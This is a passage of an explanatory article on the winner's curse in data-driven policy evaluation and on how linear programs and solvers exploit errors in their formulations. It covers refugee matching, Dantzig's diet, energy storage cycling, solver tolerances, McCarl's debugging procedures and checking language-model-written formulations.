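The critics sent their argument to both refugee-matching groups before publishing it. The original group responded with new estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-evaluated the 2018 American placements using the same data and models. The actual employment rate was 33.7 percent, and the model-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points, with a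 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Augmented inverse probability weighting gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6.

They also tried newer data, other models and other ways of handling small locations. Of the 30 intervals they report for estimates that use weighting, 23 lie entirely above zero, although the estimates share much of their data. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that regularization may have made their models understate the differences between locations, which would offset the curse. The new estimates are good evidence that matching helps, but they are too imprecise to settle whether the original figure was too high, since an interval from −4.5 to 23.6 includes the full 13.2 points, half of that and zero.

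A randomized trial avoids the problem by trying the policy on new people. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023. An algorithm recommended a canton for half of the cases, and the other half received a random recommendation under identical quotas. Placement officers made the final decision without knowing which kind of recommendation they were seeing, and they followed 97 percent of the recommendations. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3 percent.

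The 2018 study predicted that optimized placement in Switzerland would raise employment in the third year by 11 points. In the trial, the gain after 36 months was 4.6 points. This shortfall isn't a clean measure of the curse, because the real program had nationality quotas, placed people one case at a time and used less information about them. A fairer comparison uses predictions from the model the Swiss government deployed. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months in work, and the trial found 3.9. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, it also predicted a gain, but the trial found no clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which had changed the labor market since the period the training data came from.

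### Corrections and what they assume

Splitting the sample is the simplest way to remove the ordinary optimizer's curse. Analysts choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with the other. This works when comparing a few treatments, each given to a whole group, because each group's average outcome is an unbiased estimate. It doesn't remove the errors in the drug and refugee examples, because both parts of the data have the same errors.

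Splitting also leaves less data for making the choice. Suppose the true difference between two treatments equals one standard error of its estimate from the full data. An analyst who chooses with all the data picks the worse treatment 16 percent of the time, and one who chooses with half of it picks the worse treatment 24 percent of the time. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results.

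Other corrections use all the data both to choose an option and to estimate its value. Bootstrap methods estimate the expected disappointment from resampled data and subtract it. Conditional inference finds the true values that are plausible given that the chosen option won. Its confidence intervals can become infinitely long when the top two options are nearly tied, so Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a hybrid version that limits their length. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, all these corrections assume in some form that the estimates were unbiased before selection. They therefore suit A/B tests, but not policies that use a fitted model to tailor decisions to individuals.

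Even in A/B tests, a correction can leave the winner's estimate too low. *Valuing Winners* compares methods in simulations with two treatments and finds that some bootstrap corrections subtract too much when the treatments are nearly equal. The best method also depends on whether the aim is to reduce bias or regret. Suppose the true values are 10 and 12, but the estimates are 13 and 11. The first treatment wins, and its estimate is 3 above its own true value and 1 above the true value of the better treatment. The difference, 2, is the regret from choosing the wrong treatment.

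Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were equally good. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was best for every purpose. If the only goal was to minimize regret, the uncorrected estimate was best at any effect size, because bootstrap corrections don't change which treatment is chosen and splitting the data makes the choice less reliable.

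A correction can also make the optimism worse. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studies rules such as sending a discount to the 20 percent of customers who seem most likely to respond. When analysts learn a rule from the same customers they use to judge it, they commonly keep the rule but refit the outcome model on separate data. In eight settings with known effects, this increased the bias of the augmented estimate by 16 to 36 percent.

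This happens because the correction term, (Y − prediction)/p, magnifies luck in the recorded outcomes when it divides by p. Some customers rank high because of that luck. If the model was fitted to those customers, its predictions already include part of the luck, and that part isn't divided by p. A model fitted to other customers leaves all of the luck in the correction term.

Learning the rule itself on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent. However, this estimates how well the learning procedure works, not the value of the one rule learned from all the data. Seven of the eight settings used the same set of people, so the exact percentages may not hold for other populations.

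Li also tested what happens when analysts have to estimate the probabilities of past decisions. The share of cases in which inverse probability weighting was off by more than 10 percent rose from 6 percent to between 37 and 63 percent, depending on the estimation method, while the augmented estimates hardly changed. The simulated past decisions were unusually hard to model, so the increase is probably close to a worst case.

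### Policies chosen for provable improvement

Another approach is to choose a policy whose benefit the available data can confirm. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) considers both a policy's expected improvement and that improvement divided by the standard error of its weighted estimate. A higher ratio means a better chance of passing a significance test. Policies closer to the random assignment that produced the data usually have a higher ratio, because more people in the data received the treatment the policy would give them and the weights are smaller. The resulting policies often choose a person's treatment at random from several options, each with a set probability.

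They tried this on data from an experiment in which a large American pharmacy chain randomly sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination, or no message. According to a model trained on 70 percent of the patients, sending each patient the best message for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20 percent. When they estimated the improvement on the remaining patients using inverse probability weighting, it was 3.5 percent and not statistically significant. A policy chosen by the new method had a similar estimated improvement, which was significant at the 95 percent level. A more cautious policy had about half that improvement, but the result was significant at the 99 percent level.

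The method still needs past decisions that were made at random with known probabilities, and a predictive model good enough to help find real improvements. The model's forecasts also remain untrustworthy, since it greatly overestimated the benefits of the cautious policies too. The pharmacy would still need the held-out patients to estimate a policy's actual benefit.

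## How linear programs exploit mistakes in their formulation

Modelers can often trace a bad plan from a linear program to a single wrong number or missing constraint. This is because the solver usually returns a plan at a corner of the feasible region, and only a few of the constraints determine a corner's position. A fitted model, by contrast, can have small errors in thousands of predictions at once.

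### Why one number can decide the plan

If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner, because profit changes at a constant rate along any straight line. A short proof from the University of Cambridge starts with an optimal plan that is not at a corner. From there, one can move in both directions along some line. Profit must stay the same along that line, because otherwise one direction would raise it. Following such lines from one constraint to the next leads to a corner with the same profit.

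The argument works only if the region has corners. According to MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, it does exactly when it contains no straight line that is endless in both directions. Suppose both kinds of printer earned $100 and the modeler wrote down only the tray constraint. Every plan on the line C + B = 35 would then earn $3,500, and none would be a corner. Most practical models prevent this by ruling out negative quantities.

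A constraint is binding if it holds with no slack at the solution, so changing it can change the solution. At the printer factory's best plan, the binding constraints are the limit of 20 color printers and the limit of 35 on the tray machine. The plan is the solution of the equations C = 20 and C + B = 35. The limit of 30 black-and-white printers isn't binding, so the modeler could type 300 instead and still get the right plan.

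But suppose the modeler types the color limit as 200. The solver then returns a plan to make 35 color printers and no black-and-white ones, with a forecast profit of $7,000 a day. The factory can make only 20 of the color printers, which earn $4,000. Unless someone notices the tray machine's 15 spare slots and uses them, the company earns $3,000 less than forecast and $1,050 less than the $5,050 it could have earned.

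The typing error adds 120 impossible plans to the 531 possible ones. A plan picked at random from these 651 would be impossible 18 percent of the time. But the solver always picks an impossible plan, because every plan that seems to earn more than $5,050 is impossible. The size of the error hardly matters, since any color limit of 35 or more leads to the same plan.

Mistakes that make a constraint too tight are harder to notice. If the modeler types 2 instead of 20 for the limit on color printers, the solver returns a plan to make 2 color printers and 30 black-and-white ones, for a daily profit of $2,500. The factory can carry out this plan and will earn exactly what the solver predicted, so the results don't show that it could be earning $2,550 a day more.

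### Unbounded, infeasible or absurd

AIMMS's *Introduction and motivation*, part of a modeling program's manual, lists mistakes that have caused surprising results in practice. They include wrong signs, typing errors, wrong units of measurement, forgotten bounds, reversed constraints and missing blocks of constraints. The result depends on how the mistake changes the feasible region. Rajgopal (2020) explains in course notes that every linear program either has one best plan, has infinitely many equally good ones, is unbounded or is infeasible.

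In an unbounded problem, the objective can improve without limit. Suppose the modeler forgets both the color limit and the rule against negative production. Replacing a black-and-white printer with a color one adds $130 and uses no extra tray capacity. A plan of 1,035 color printers and minus 1,000 black-and-white ones seems to earn $137,000 a day, and each further replacement adds another $130.

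A problem is infeasible when no plan satisfies all its constraints. For example, if the modeler types a minus sign in front of the tray limit, the total number of printers must be at most −35, but the number of each kind must still be at least zero.

For both of these, the solver returns a message instead of a plan, so the modeler knows something is wrong, though finding the mistake may take a while. The mistyped limit of 200 is more dangerous because the solver reports an optimal solution, as it would for a correct formulation. Only someone who knows the factory can tell the plan is impossible. Whether a missing limit produces a warning can depend on the rest of the formulation. Without the color limit, the solver returns the plan for 35 color printers, and the problem becomes unbounded only if the rule against negative production is missing too.

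### Diets that meet every requirement

A formulation can also have correct numbers but omit a constraint that everyone takes for granted. Dominguez Velad's *Diet lecture* works through an example from the AMPL textbook, which seeks the cheapest week of packaged dinners that supplies at least 700 percent of the daily requirement for each of four vitamins. Given eight kinds of dinner to choose from, the solver returns 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20.

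This is the cheapest diet. Macaroni and cheese costs $1.89 a package and supplies 15 percent of a day's vitamin B2, or 12.6 cents per percentage point. No other dinner supplies B2 more cheaply, so no diet can cost less than 700 × 12.6 cents, which is $88.20. The macaroni also supplies enough of the other three vitamins.

Dominguez Velad then changes the constraints:

| Constraints | Solution | Cost |
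|---|---|---|
| At least 700% of each vitamin | 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese | $88.20 |
| Exactly 700% of each vitamin | About 19.5 chicken, 16.3 macaroni and cheese, 4.3 meat loaf | $89.99 |
| At least 700%, with 2 to 10 packages of each dinner, at most 40,000 mg of sodium and 16,000 to 24,000 calories | None (infeasible) | – |
| The same, with up to 50,000 mg of sodium | A mix of all eight dinners | $118.06 |
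| The same, in whole packages | A noticeably different mix | About $119.30 |

Requiring exact amounts happens to make the diet more varied, but it doesn't reflect what people want, since nobody minds some extra vitamin C. The limits on packages, sodium and calories are closer to what a person would want, but together they rule out every diet. The solver's last attempt had too little vitamin B2 and had already reached the sodium limit. Raising that limit makes a solution possible, but the new limit allows more than 7,000 mg of sodium a day, which a nutritionist might well reject.

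The fourth diet includes 5.36 packages of beef and 9.31 of spaghetti. Rounding both up breaks the sodium limit, while rounding both down leaves too little vitamin B2. When the modeler requires whole packages, the amounts of three foods change by at least two packages each.

George Stigler, the economist who assembled the data for the original diet problem, knew that his formulation left out most of what people want from food. Conversable Economist quotes his comment that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Low-cost diets by professional dietitians cost two or three times as much as his, and he attributed the difference to the dietitians' concern for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods.

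*Optimized Diet*, a section of a textbook on linear programming, describes a restaurant that adds vegetables to its dishes to satisfy inspectors. The cheapest solution includes 290 grams of pickled cucumber per dish, because the restaurant has a stock of cucumbers that it probably can't sell and values them at very little. The textbook also retells the story of Dantzig's weight-loss diet. In its version, the solver recommended several liters of vinegar a day and, after he removed vinegar, a diet based on about 200 bouillon cubes.

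The textbook calls this a story "whose truth is not entirely out of the question". Dantzig told it himself at least twice. The amount of vinegar is 500 gallons in his 1990 essay and "a couple of gallons" in his interview with INFORMS, but both versions have 200 bouillon cubes.

According to the essay, Dantzig wanted to feel full, so he maximized the weight of his food minus the weight of the water in it. His data source gave the water content of vinegar as zero, which made vinegar count as solid food. The next solution included bouillon cubes because the formulation had no limit on salt. Dantzig dissolved four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements did not limit salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it.

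Dantzig limited himself to three bouillon cubes a day, which he described as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The next diet included two pounds of bran. After he limited bran, the solver returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran, apparently because the two foods were nutritionally similar. This is a small, real example of what Arbital calls a nearest unblocked strategy.

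Each of Dantzig's changes was sensible, but after four runs he still had no diet he could eat. The list had more than 500 foods, so it is hard to guess how many more changes he would have needed. His wife, Anne, lost patience and put him on her own diet, using some ideas from the menus. He lost 22 pounds on it.

### A network with two paths between every pair

The same thing happens with solvers that use other methods. IBM's *Define all constraints*, an advice page for users of its CP Optimizer, describes the design of a telecommunication network. The client wants the network to be reliable and asks for at least two paths between every pair of points. The solver connects all the points in one huge loop, which satisfies the request because signals can travel around it in either direction.

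A loop is also the cheapest such network if every link costs the same. Each point needs at least two links to have two separate paths, and each link joins two points, so a network of 100 points needs at least 100 links, which is exactly what a loop uses. But if the link between two neighbors fails, their signals have to pass through the other 99 links, and a second failure splits the network in two. In IBM's example, the client rejects the design, and the modeler adds limits on path length.

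### Storage that wastes electricity

An absurdity in a year of hourly figures is much harder to notice than a single huge loop on a map. Kittel and Schill (2021), in *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling*, describe such an absurdity in the models that researchers use to plan electricity systems. These models find the cheapest combination of power plants and storage that meets demand. Many also require renewable sources to generate some minimum amount, such as 80 percent of demand.

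When there is more wind and sun than anyone needs, the sensible response is to turn some of the generators down. But electricity that a wind farm never generates does not count toward the target, while electricity that it generates and a storage unit then wastes often does. Kittel and Schill give the example of an hour with a demand of 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and storage that loses 20 percent of what goes in:

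| | Normal operation | Charging and discharging at once |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable generation | 100 MWh | 102 MWh |
| Sent to storage | 0 | 10 MWh |
| Returned from storage | 0 | 8 MWh |
| Delivered to customers | 100 MWh | 100 MWh |
| Lost | 0 | 2 MWh |

The extra 2 MWh count toward the target although nobody uses them. Wasting electricity costs less than building another wind turbine, so the solver wastes it whenever there is a surplus.

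Kittel and Schill measured the effect in a simplified model of the German power system with an 80 percent renewable energy target. When the target ignored storage losses, the solution had less wind power and more coal generation, and carbon dioxide emissions were 25 percent higher than when renewable sources had to cover all the losses. Some of that increase comes from the looser target, which requires less renewable generation even without any wasted energy.

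They also tried a target that counts 80 percent of the losses, which seems the fairest definition. Wasting 2 MWh then raises the requirement by 1.6 MWh, so the system gets only 0.4 MWh closer to meeting it. Emissions were only 6 percent higher, but the solver ran more electricity through storage needlessly than when the target ignored losses, because each wasted unit now contributed less toward the target. The waste stopped completely only when the target counted all the losses.

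By 2021, people who worked on 12 of the 18 European energy models in Kittel and Schill's survey had seen this behavior. Yet Kittel and Schill found no earlier description of it in the literature and suspected that other modelers had missed or ignored it. The total cost and the mix of power plants can look reasonable, and the problem shows up only when someone checks whether storage is charging and discharging in the same hour.

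An obvious repair is to forbid a storage unit from charging and discharging at the same time. But Parzen, Kittel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* that the solver can then charge storage in one region while discharging it in another, or alternate between hours. The rule also adds yes-or-no choices, which make the problem much harder to solve.

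Storage can waste power even without a renewable target. *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation* (Prat, Lusby and Pinson, 2025) studies a storage owner who trades electricity for profit. Modelers often leave out the rule against charging and discharging at the same time to keep the problem an ordinary linear program. This is safe as long as prices are never negative, since wasting electricity then earns nothing. But at a price of −€50 per MWh, the market pays people to take electricity. Buying 10 MWh and selling 8 in the same hour then earns €100 and leaves the storage no fuller, so the solver can do it again in the next hour.

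Prat and colleagues prove that if prices stay negative for long enough (how long depends on the storage system), every optimal solution of the simplified model includes this impossible operation. They also note that negative prices are becoming more common as renewable generation grows. So a simplification that used to work well can fail when someone updates the model's prices.

### Solutions that are only nearly feasible

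Even a complete and correct formulation can be exploited slightly, because computers round most fractions. Solvers therefore accept a solution that misses a constraint by less than a small amount called a tolerance. Gurobi, a widely used solver, has a default tolerance of 0.000001 for ordinary constraints and 0.00001 for variables that must be whole numbers, according to the manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*.

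These amounts are usually harmless, but a common way of writing yes-or-no decisions can magnify them. Suppose a factory can make a product only if it pays to open a production line. The modeler writes x for the quantity produced and y for the decision, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and adds the constraint

```
x ≤ 1,000,000y
```

If y is 0, x must be 0, and if y is 1, x is effectively unlimited. Modelers call this a big-M constraint, after the large number M that multiplies y. But the solver also accepts 0.0000099999 as zero for y, which lets x reach 9.999 when M is a million. The factory can then make almost 10 units on a line that is supposed to be closed. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*, another page of the manual, calls this a trickle flow.

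This effect could occur in the printer factory if the company can pay $2,000 to rent a second color line that makes up to 8 extra color printers a day. Each extra color printer replaces a black-and-white one on the tray machine and adds $130, so all 8 add only $1,040 and the company should not rent the line. Solvers usually begin by letting y take any value between 0 and 1, since that gives an ordinary linear program. Rent rises with y, so the best solution of that program sets y to 0.000008, just enough to allow 8 extra printers. The solver accepts this value because it is close enough to zero. The resulting plan is for 28 color printers and 7 black-and-white ones, with a profit of $6,090 and a rent of 1.6 cents.

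A good solver would probably avoid this mistake in such a small problem by replacing the million with 8 before it starts. In a large model, it may lack the information to do so. If the modeler knows that x can never exceed 1,000 and uses that as M, the same tolerance allows only 0.01 of a unit. Gurobi also points out that the solver accepts nearly feasible solutions that its ordinary search happens to reach, but does not deliberately look for them. The search reaches one here because a smaller y means a lower rent.

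Rescaling can have a similar effect. Solvers often divide a constraint by its largest coefficient to make the arithmetic more reliable. Klotz (2014), in *Identification, Assessment, and Correction of Ill-Conditioning and Numerical Instability*, gives this example, in which z is 0 or 1:

```
3y₁ + 5y₂ + 799,988z ≤ 800,000
```

When z is 1, the constraint means that 3y₁ + 5y₂ can be at most 12. Setting y₁ to 0 and y₂ to 2.5 gives 12.5, which is 0.5 too much. But after the solver divides everything by 799,988, the excess becomes about 0.0000006, which is within the tolerance. Klotz, who worked on IBM's CPLEX solver, says that such cases are rare and that CPLEX would not make this mistake on such a simple problem.

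Solver tolerances also affect the energy models. In models without a renewable target, wasting surplus electricity and generating less of it are often both free, so the objective favors neither. Parzen and colleagues added a running cost to the generators or to parts of the storage system so that pointless cycling would no longer be free. At high solver accuracy, €1 per MWh was enough to stop the cycling. It took €10 at medium accuracy and €100 at low accuracy, which is far more than a wind farm or storage unit plausibly costs to run.

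## How modelers find and repair the errors

Dantzig's vinegar diet and the telecommunication network in one huge loop did no harm because someone looked at each solution, objected to it and changed the formulation. In this reformulation loop, the modeler solves the problem, inspects the solution, finds the model error behind whatever looks wrong, corrects it and solves again.

Sometimes the person who objects to an answer can identify the error, as when the printer factory's production manager points out that the tray machine can't handle 50 printers a day. Often they know only that the answer is ridiculous, and the modeler has to find the cause among thousands of constraints. In 1984, the agricultural economist Bruce McCarl advised modelers to find out why a faulty model had failed, repair it and solve it again. D. J. Pannell replied in a 1997 textbook that following these simple instructions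 could be "extremely difficult and time consuming". *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (McCarl, 1998) then gave step-by-step procedures for models that are unbounded, infeasible, or solvable but absurd.

McCarl's example has two farms that grow corn and hay and raise cattle. Each farm owns 100 acres and can rent more for $100 an acre, up to 200 acres on Farm 1 and 700 on Farm 2. Each animal needs half an acre as well as its feed, and each farm must sell at least 50 head. A farm can sell its crops, feed them to its cattle or ship them to the other farm. The solver looks for the most profitable plan. McCarl damages this model in three ways and shows how to find the damage.

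### Unbounded and infeasible models

McCarl makes the model unbounded by removing the limits on rented land and entering Farm 1's cattle price in cents, so that 70 cents a pound becomes $70. Each animal on Farm 1 then earns $76,415 before feed and land, instead of $185. The solver reports that profit can grow without limit but doesn't locate the mistake.

To find the mistake, McCarl gives every profitable activity a very large upper limit, in this case a million, and solves again. The solver now returns a plan in which the activities involved in the mistake have enormous values. Farm 1 has a million cattle and rents more than 900,000 acres, while Farm 2 has 50 cattle and 75 acres of crops. So the modeler needs to check only cattle, crops and land on Farm 1. In McCarl's experience, this can narrow the search from thousands of variables and constraints to five or six.

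The modeler still has to look at all of them, because repairing either mistake removes the warning even if the other remains. If the modeler restores only the land limits, the solver returns an "optimal" plan with 600 cattle on Farm 1 and a profit of more than $45 million.

McCarl makes the model infeasible by raising the land each animal needs from half an acre to 10 acres. Farm 1's 50 cattle would then need 500 acres, but the farm can have at most 300. His procedure adds artificial variables, which fill the gap in any constraint that the real activities can't satisfy, at a huge penalty. Here they act as imaginary cattle that cost $1 million each. The solver uses as few as it can, so Farm 1 ends up with 30 real cattle and 20 imaginary ones.

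The imaginary cattle show which requirement the farm cannot meet, but the mistake is elsewhere, so McCarl uses the shadow prices to find it. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best objective value changes per unit change in the constraint's limit, and it holds only over a limited range. At the printer factory, one more slot on the tray machine would allow one more black-and-white printer, so the slot's shadow price is $70. On Farm 1, ten more acres would replace one imaginary animal with a real one, so an acre's shadow price is about $100,000. The limit on rented land and the minimum herd also have huge shadow prices, and the modeler can ignore most of the other constraints.

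The rule against negative crop acreage also has a huge shadow price, because minus 10 acres of corn would make room for another animal. The arithmetic is the same as for the minus 5 printers. McCarl advises taking such findings with a "grain of salt".

Several solvers can now find the conflict directly by searching for an irreducible infeasible set. This is a group of constraints that cannot all hold at once, but can if the modeler removes any one of them. Finding the set doesn't settle which constraint is wrong. GAMS's *Misbehaving Model* (2017), a newsletter that McCarl wrote for users of the modeling language GAMS, gives this example:

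```
50x₁ + x₂ ≤ 65
x₁ ≥ 20
x₂ ≥ 0
```

If x₁ is at least 20, the left side of the first line is at least 1,000. Perhaps the 65 is a typo for a number above 1,000. But the 50 could also be a mistake for 0.5, or the 20 for 0.2, or x₂ could be allowed to be negative. Only someone who knows what the numbers stand for can choose among these repairs.

### Tracing an absurd optimum to its cause

In the third version of the farm model, the solver reports an optimal solution and gives no warning. McCarl drops the minimum herd and enters Farm 2's corn yield in pounds instead of bushels. A bushel of corn weighs 56 pounds, so the code multiplies the true yield of 128 bushels an acre by 56 to get 7,168. This code appears in a longer version of the paper, McCarl's *Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*. In the solution, Farm 2 rents all the land it can, plants 800 acres of corn and keeps no cattle. The forecast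 profit for the two farms is $12,867,960.

Suppose the modeler first notices the reduced cost of cattle on Farm 2, which is the amount by which total profit would fall if the farm raised one animal anyway. It is about $8,054. McCarl would expect a normal return of $150 to $200 a head, so a loss of this size makes no sense. He finds the reason with a procedure he calls budgeting, which lists everything an animal uses and values it at its shadow price:

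| Item | Amount per animal | Shadow price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 38.48 bushels | $2.29 | $88.04 |
| Hay | 0.74 tons | $53.54 | $39.62 |
| Land | 0.5 acres | $16,160.40 | $8,080.20 |
| Income before feed and land | | | −$153.20 |
| Net cost | | | $8,054.66 |

The figures for corn and hay are reasonable, but land that rents for $100 an acre cannot be worth $16,160. To find out what makes it so valuable, the modeler budgets corn next, because Farm 2 uses all its land for corn. An acre yields 7,168 bushels, each worth about $2.29 (the $2.40 price at Farm 1 minus 11 cents for shipping), for a total of $16,400. Subtracting the $240 cost of growing an acre of corn leaves $16,160. The price and growing cost are normal, so the error must be in the yield.

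Row summing reaches the same number by following quantities instead of values. The modeler picks a suspicious total and adds up the terms of the equation it appears in. The profit of nearly $12.9 million comes mostly from Farm 1's corn sales, which bring in $13,747,853 for 5,728,272 bushels. Farm 1 grows no corn, but its corn supply equation includes 5,734,400 bushels from Farm 2, of which the cattle eat 6,128. In Farm 2's supply equation, those bushels come from 800 acres at 7,168 bushels an acre.

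With the yield corrected to 128, the best plan has 200 cattle on Farm 1 and about 8 on Farm 2, and rents no land. It earns about $15,200, and an acre on Farm 2 is worth $53.

McCarl distributed a free program that produced these tables automatically. But the modeler has to know roughly what an acre of land or a head of cattle is worth to decide which number to follow. McCarl says budgeting always requires such expectations.

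### Habits that prevent errors or expose them early

In *Optimization Tradecraft* (2008), Gerald Brown and Richard Rosenthal of the Naval Postgraduate School draw on hundreds of projects for companies and the military. They recommend putting a limit on every decision variable before solving anything. Working out the limits also tests the data. For example, a modeler can calculate how many cars all the steel produced in the world this year would make. If the answer is 2.1 cars or 10 trillion, there is a mistake in the data or in the way the formulation uses steel. In the farm model, the modeler could have limited corn shipments from Farm 2 to 200,000 bushels, about twice what 800 acres can grow. The solution would have hit that limit, and the modeler would have known that something was wrong.

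They also suggest attaching a price to breaking a constraint, which makes it an elastic constraint. Suppose the printer factory can run its tray machine overtime for $50 per extra printer. Write s for the number of printers above the usual 35:

```
maximize    200C + 70B − 50s
subject to  C + B ≤ 35 + s
```

with the other constraints unchanged. The solver now makes 20 color printers and 30 black-and-white ones, uses 15 overtime slots and earns $5,350 a day. If overtime cost $90, the solver would keep to 35 printers, since an extra black-and-white printer earns only $70.

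Brown and Rosenthal argue that no constraint is infinitely valuable. Managers can often get a restriction relaxed with a phone call, and a model that puts a price on violating each restriction shows them which ones are worth relaxing. In Brown and Rosenthal's experience, turning executives' instructions into strict constraints always produces an infeasible model. However, the price has to reflect how firm the restriction is. If the tray machine physically cannot handle a 36th printer, a price of $50 gives an impossible plan, just as a missing constraint would.

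Another of their habits applies to repeated planning, where a small change in the data can move the solution to a distant corner. Suppose color printers earn $101 and black-and-white ones $100, so the best plan is again 20 color and 15 black-and-white. If the profit on a color printer drops to $99, the best plan becomes 5 color and 30 black-and-white. The factory would have to switch 15 printers a day from one team to the other to earn another $15. Brown and Rosenthal warn that modelers will lose the client's trust through pointless changes like this. They recommend persistence, which means giving the solver the previous plan and limiting how far the new one can depart from it. For instance, a constraint might let the use of some resource change by at most 2 percent, or let at most three yes-or-no decisions change.

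The end of the planning period can also cause errors. If a model stops on December 31, stock left over on that day has no value in the objective, so the solver tends to run it down to nothing. Modelers can require a reserve, such as enough stock for the next 90 days, or they can plan well past the date that matters and discard the later part of the plan.

### The loop at a large manufacturer

One recent case involved several of these methods. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes introducing optimization at an unnamed company, one of the world's largest manufacturers. Dozens of planners had each kept their own spreadsheet, and a coordinator had reconciled the spreadsheets by hand. The first prototype took a few weeks to build and solved in a minute or two, but getting the planners to accept its results took much longer.

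The planners agreed to use the model if it respected all their existing rules. In one meeting, a planner said the plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product. Another said that no product could exceed 40 percent of the plant's output, and a third that the plant could make at most 1,000 units in total. Since 40 percent of 1,000 is 400, no plan could satisfy all three. Under the old process, someone would have quietly adjusted a forecast. The solver reported the problem as infeasible and returned these three rules as the irreducible infeasible set. One planner eventually said the 600-unit minimum could be lowered if some customers were willing to wait until the next month.

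DeJans then calculated the cost of each constraint the planners most wanted to protect. One was a minimum purchase from a supplier, which a procurement manager had negotiated three years earlier and never revisited. It was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and the manager removed it that afternoon. As with the mistyped limit of 2 color printers, inspecting the plan would probably not have exposed the mistake.

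The objective also left out the need for steady production. To maximize profit, the solver moved production from one product to another each month, which the plants and suppliers could not handle. Planners had always smoothed production by hand and considered it common sense, so nobody had listed it as a goal. DeJans changed the model to maximize profit first and then, among plans with nearly the maximum profit, pick the one with the smallest monthly swings. The planners also received several near-optimal plans to choose from. In one case, the third-best plan gave up 0.3 percent of the margin but avoided a troublesome changeover on the production line.

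Over two years, according to DeJans, the company gained more than 40,000 units of output a year and nearly $400 million in profit. These are approximate figures from someone who worked on the project, and there was no comparison group. DeJans also describes how the loop can go wrong. People who dislike a model's answer usually say the model doesn't capture their situation, then add constraints until it gives the answer they want, rather than reject it openly. It can be hard for the modeler to tell whether an objection points to a real omission or protects an old habit.

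### How practitioners check their models

The interviews by Lawless and colleagues suggest that most checking is less systematic than McCarl's procedures. The researchers divide the work into six stages: finding out what the problem is, processing the data, developing the model, implementing it in code, validating it and deploying it. The 15 interviewees moved back and forth among them.

Many interviewees relied on what the researchers call "sniff tests", looking over a solution to judge whether it made sense. One began with no constraints and added them one at a time, checking whether the solution changed as expected. A consultant wrote separate programs to check the data and the solutions. Another interviewee, who worked on school scheduling, found that showing people a draft was the best way to get them to think critically about whether it would work for them. Large solutions are hard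 to judge, so modelers used small test cases and pictures, such as a sample course schedule for an administrator or a technical drawing for an engineer.

Speed matters because each correction requires another run. The consultant recalled a model that took 48 hours to solve, which made it "really hard" to improve. Another team's first model took more than 24 hours, so they split the problem into smaller stages and used approximate methods.

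Six of the 15 interviewees were doctoral students, and the researchers recruited six people through personal connections. The study is useful for learning how modelers look for errors, but not for estimating how many they miss.

### Formulations written by language models

When a language model writes the formulation, the modeler may not have thought through each constraint, so checking matters even more. Researchers usually grade these formulations by solving them and comparing the best objective value with a known answer. A wrong formulation can pass this test. If a formulation of the printer problem omits the limit of 30 black-and-white printers, the solver still returns the correct plan and profit of $5,050. But if the company buys a tray machine that can handle 60 printers a day, the same formulation will produce a plan for 40 black-and-white printers, 10 more than the team can make.

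In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often formulations with the right objective value contain a structural error. They gave 484 problems to each of 13 language models, and specialists in operations research checked all 6,292 formulations. The share with an error was about 12 percent overall, ranging from 1.0 percent for one language model to 31.1 percent for another. Typical errors include writing "at most two" where the problem says "exactly two" and allowing fractions of things that come only in whole units.

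Li and colleagues left out stronger systems such as GPT-5.4 because the problems were so easy that these systems made too few errors to study. The rates therefore describe fairly weak language models on fairly simple problems. On harder problems, running without an error message can be little evidence that a formulation is correct. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that on problems combining several features, 91.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations gave a feasible solution but only 0.5 percent were correct. The survey also estimates that sending a solver's error messages back to the language model addresses only 21 to 31 percent of failures.

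Some checks can be automated. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed tests that change the numbers in a problem and solve it again. For instance, adding capacity should never lower the best profit, and if every requirement is zero, the cheapest plan should cost nothing. They tried the tests on 326 correct formulations and on thousands of copies, each with one deliberate change. Of the copies with the main kinds of error, 24 percent still gave the right objective value.

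The tests never flagged a correct formulation. Given only the formulation and a list of what each number in the problem stands for, they caught 29 percent of the altered copies. They caught none of the copies with a missing constraint, because a formulation without a constraint behaves exactly like a correct formulation of a simpler problem. Customers also complain most often about missing constraints, at least according to the analyst who told Lawless and colleagues that something was missing "99% of the time".

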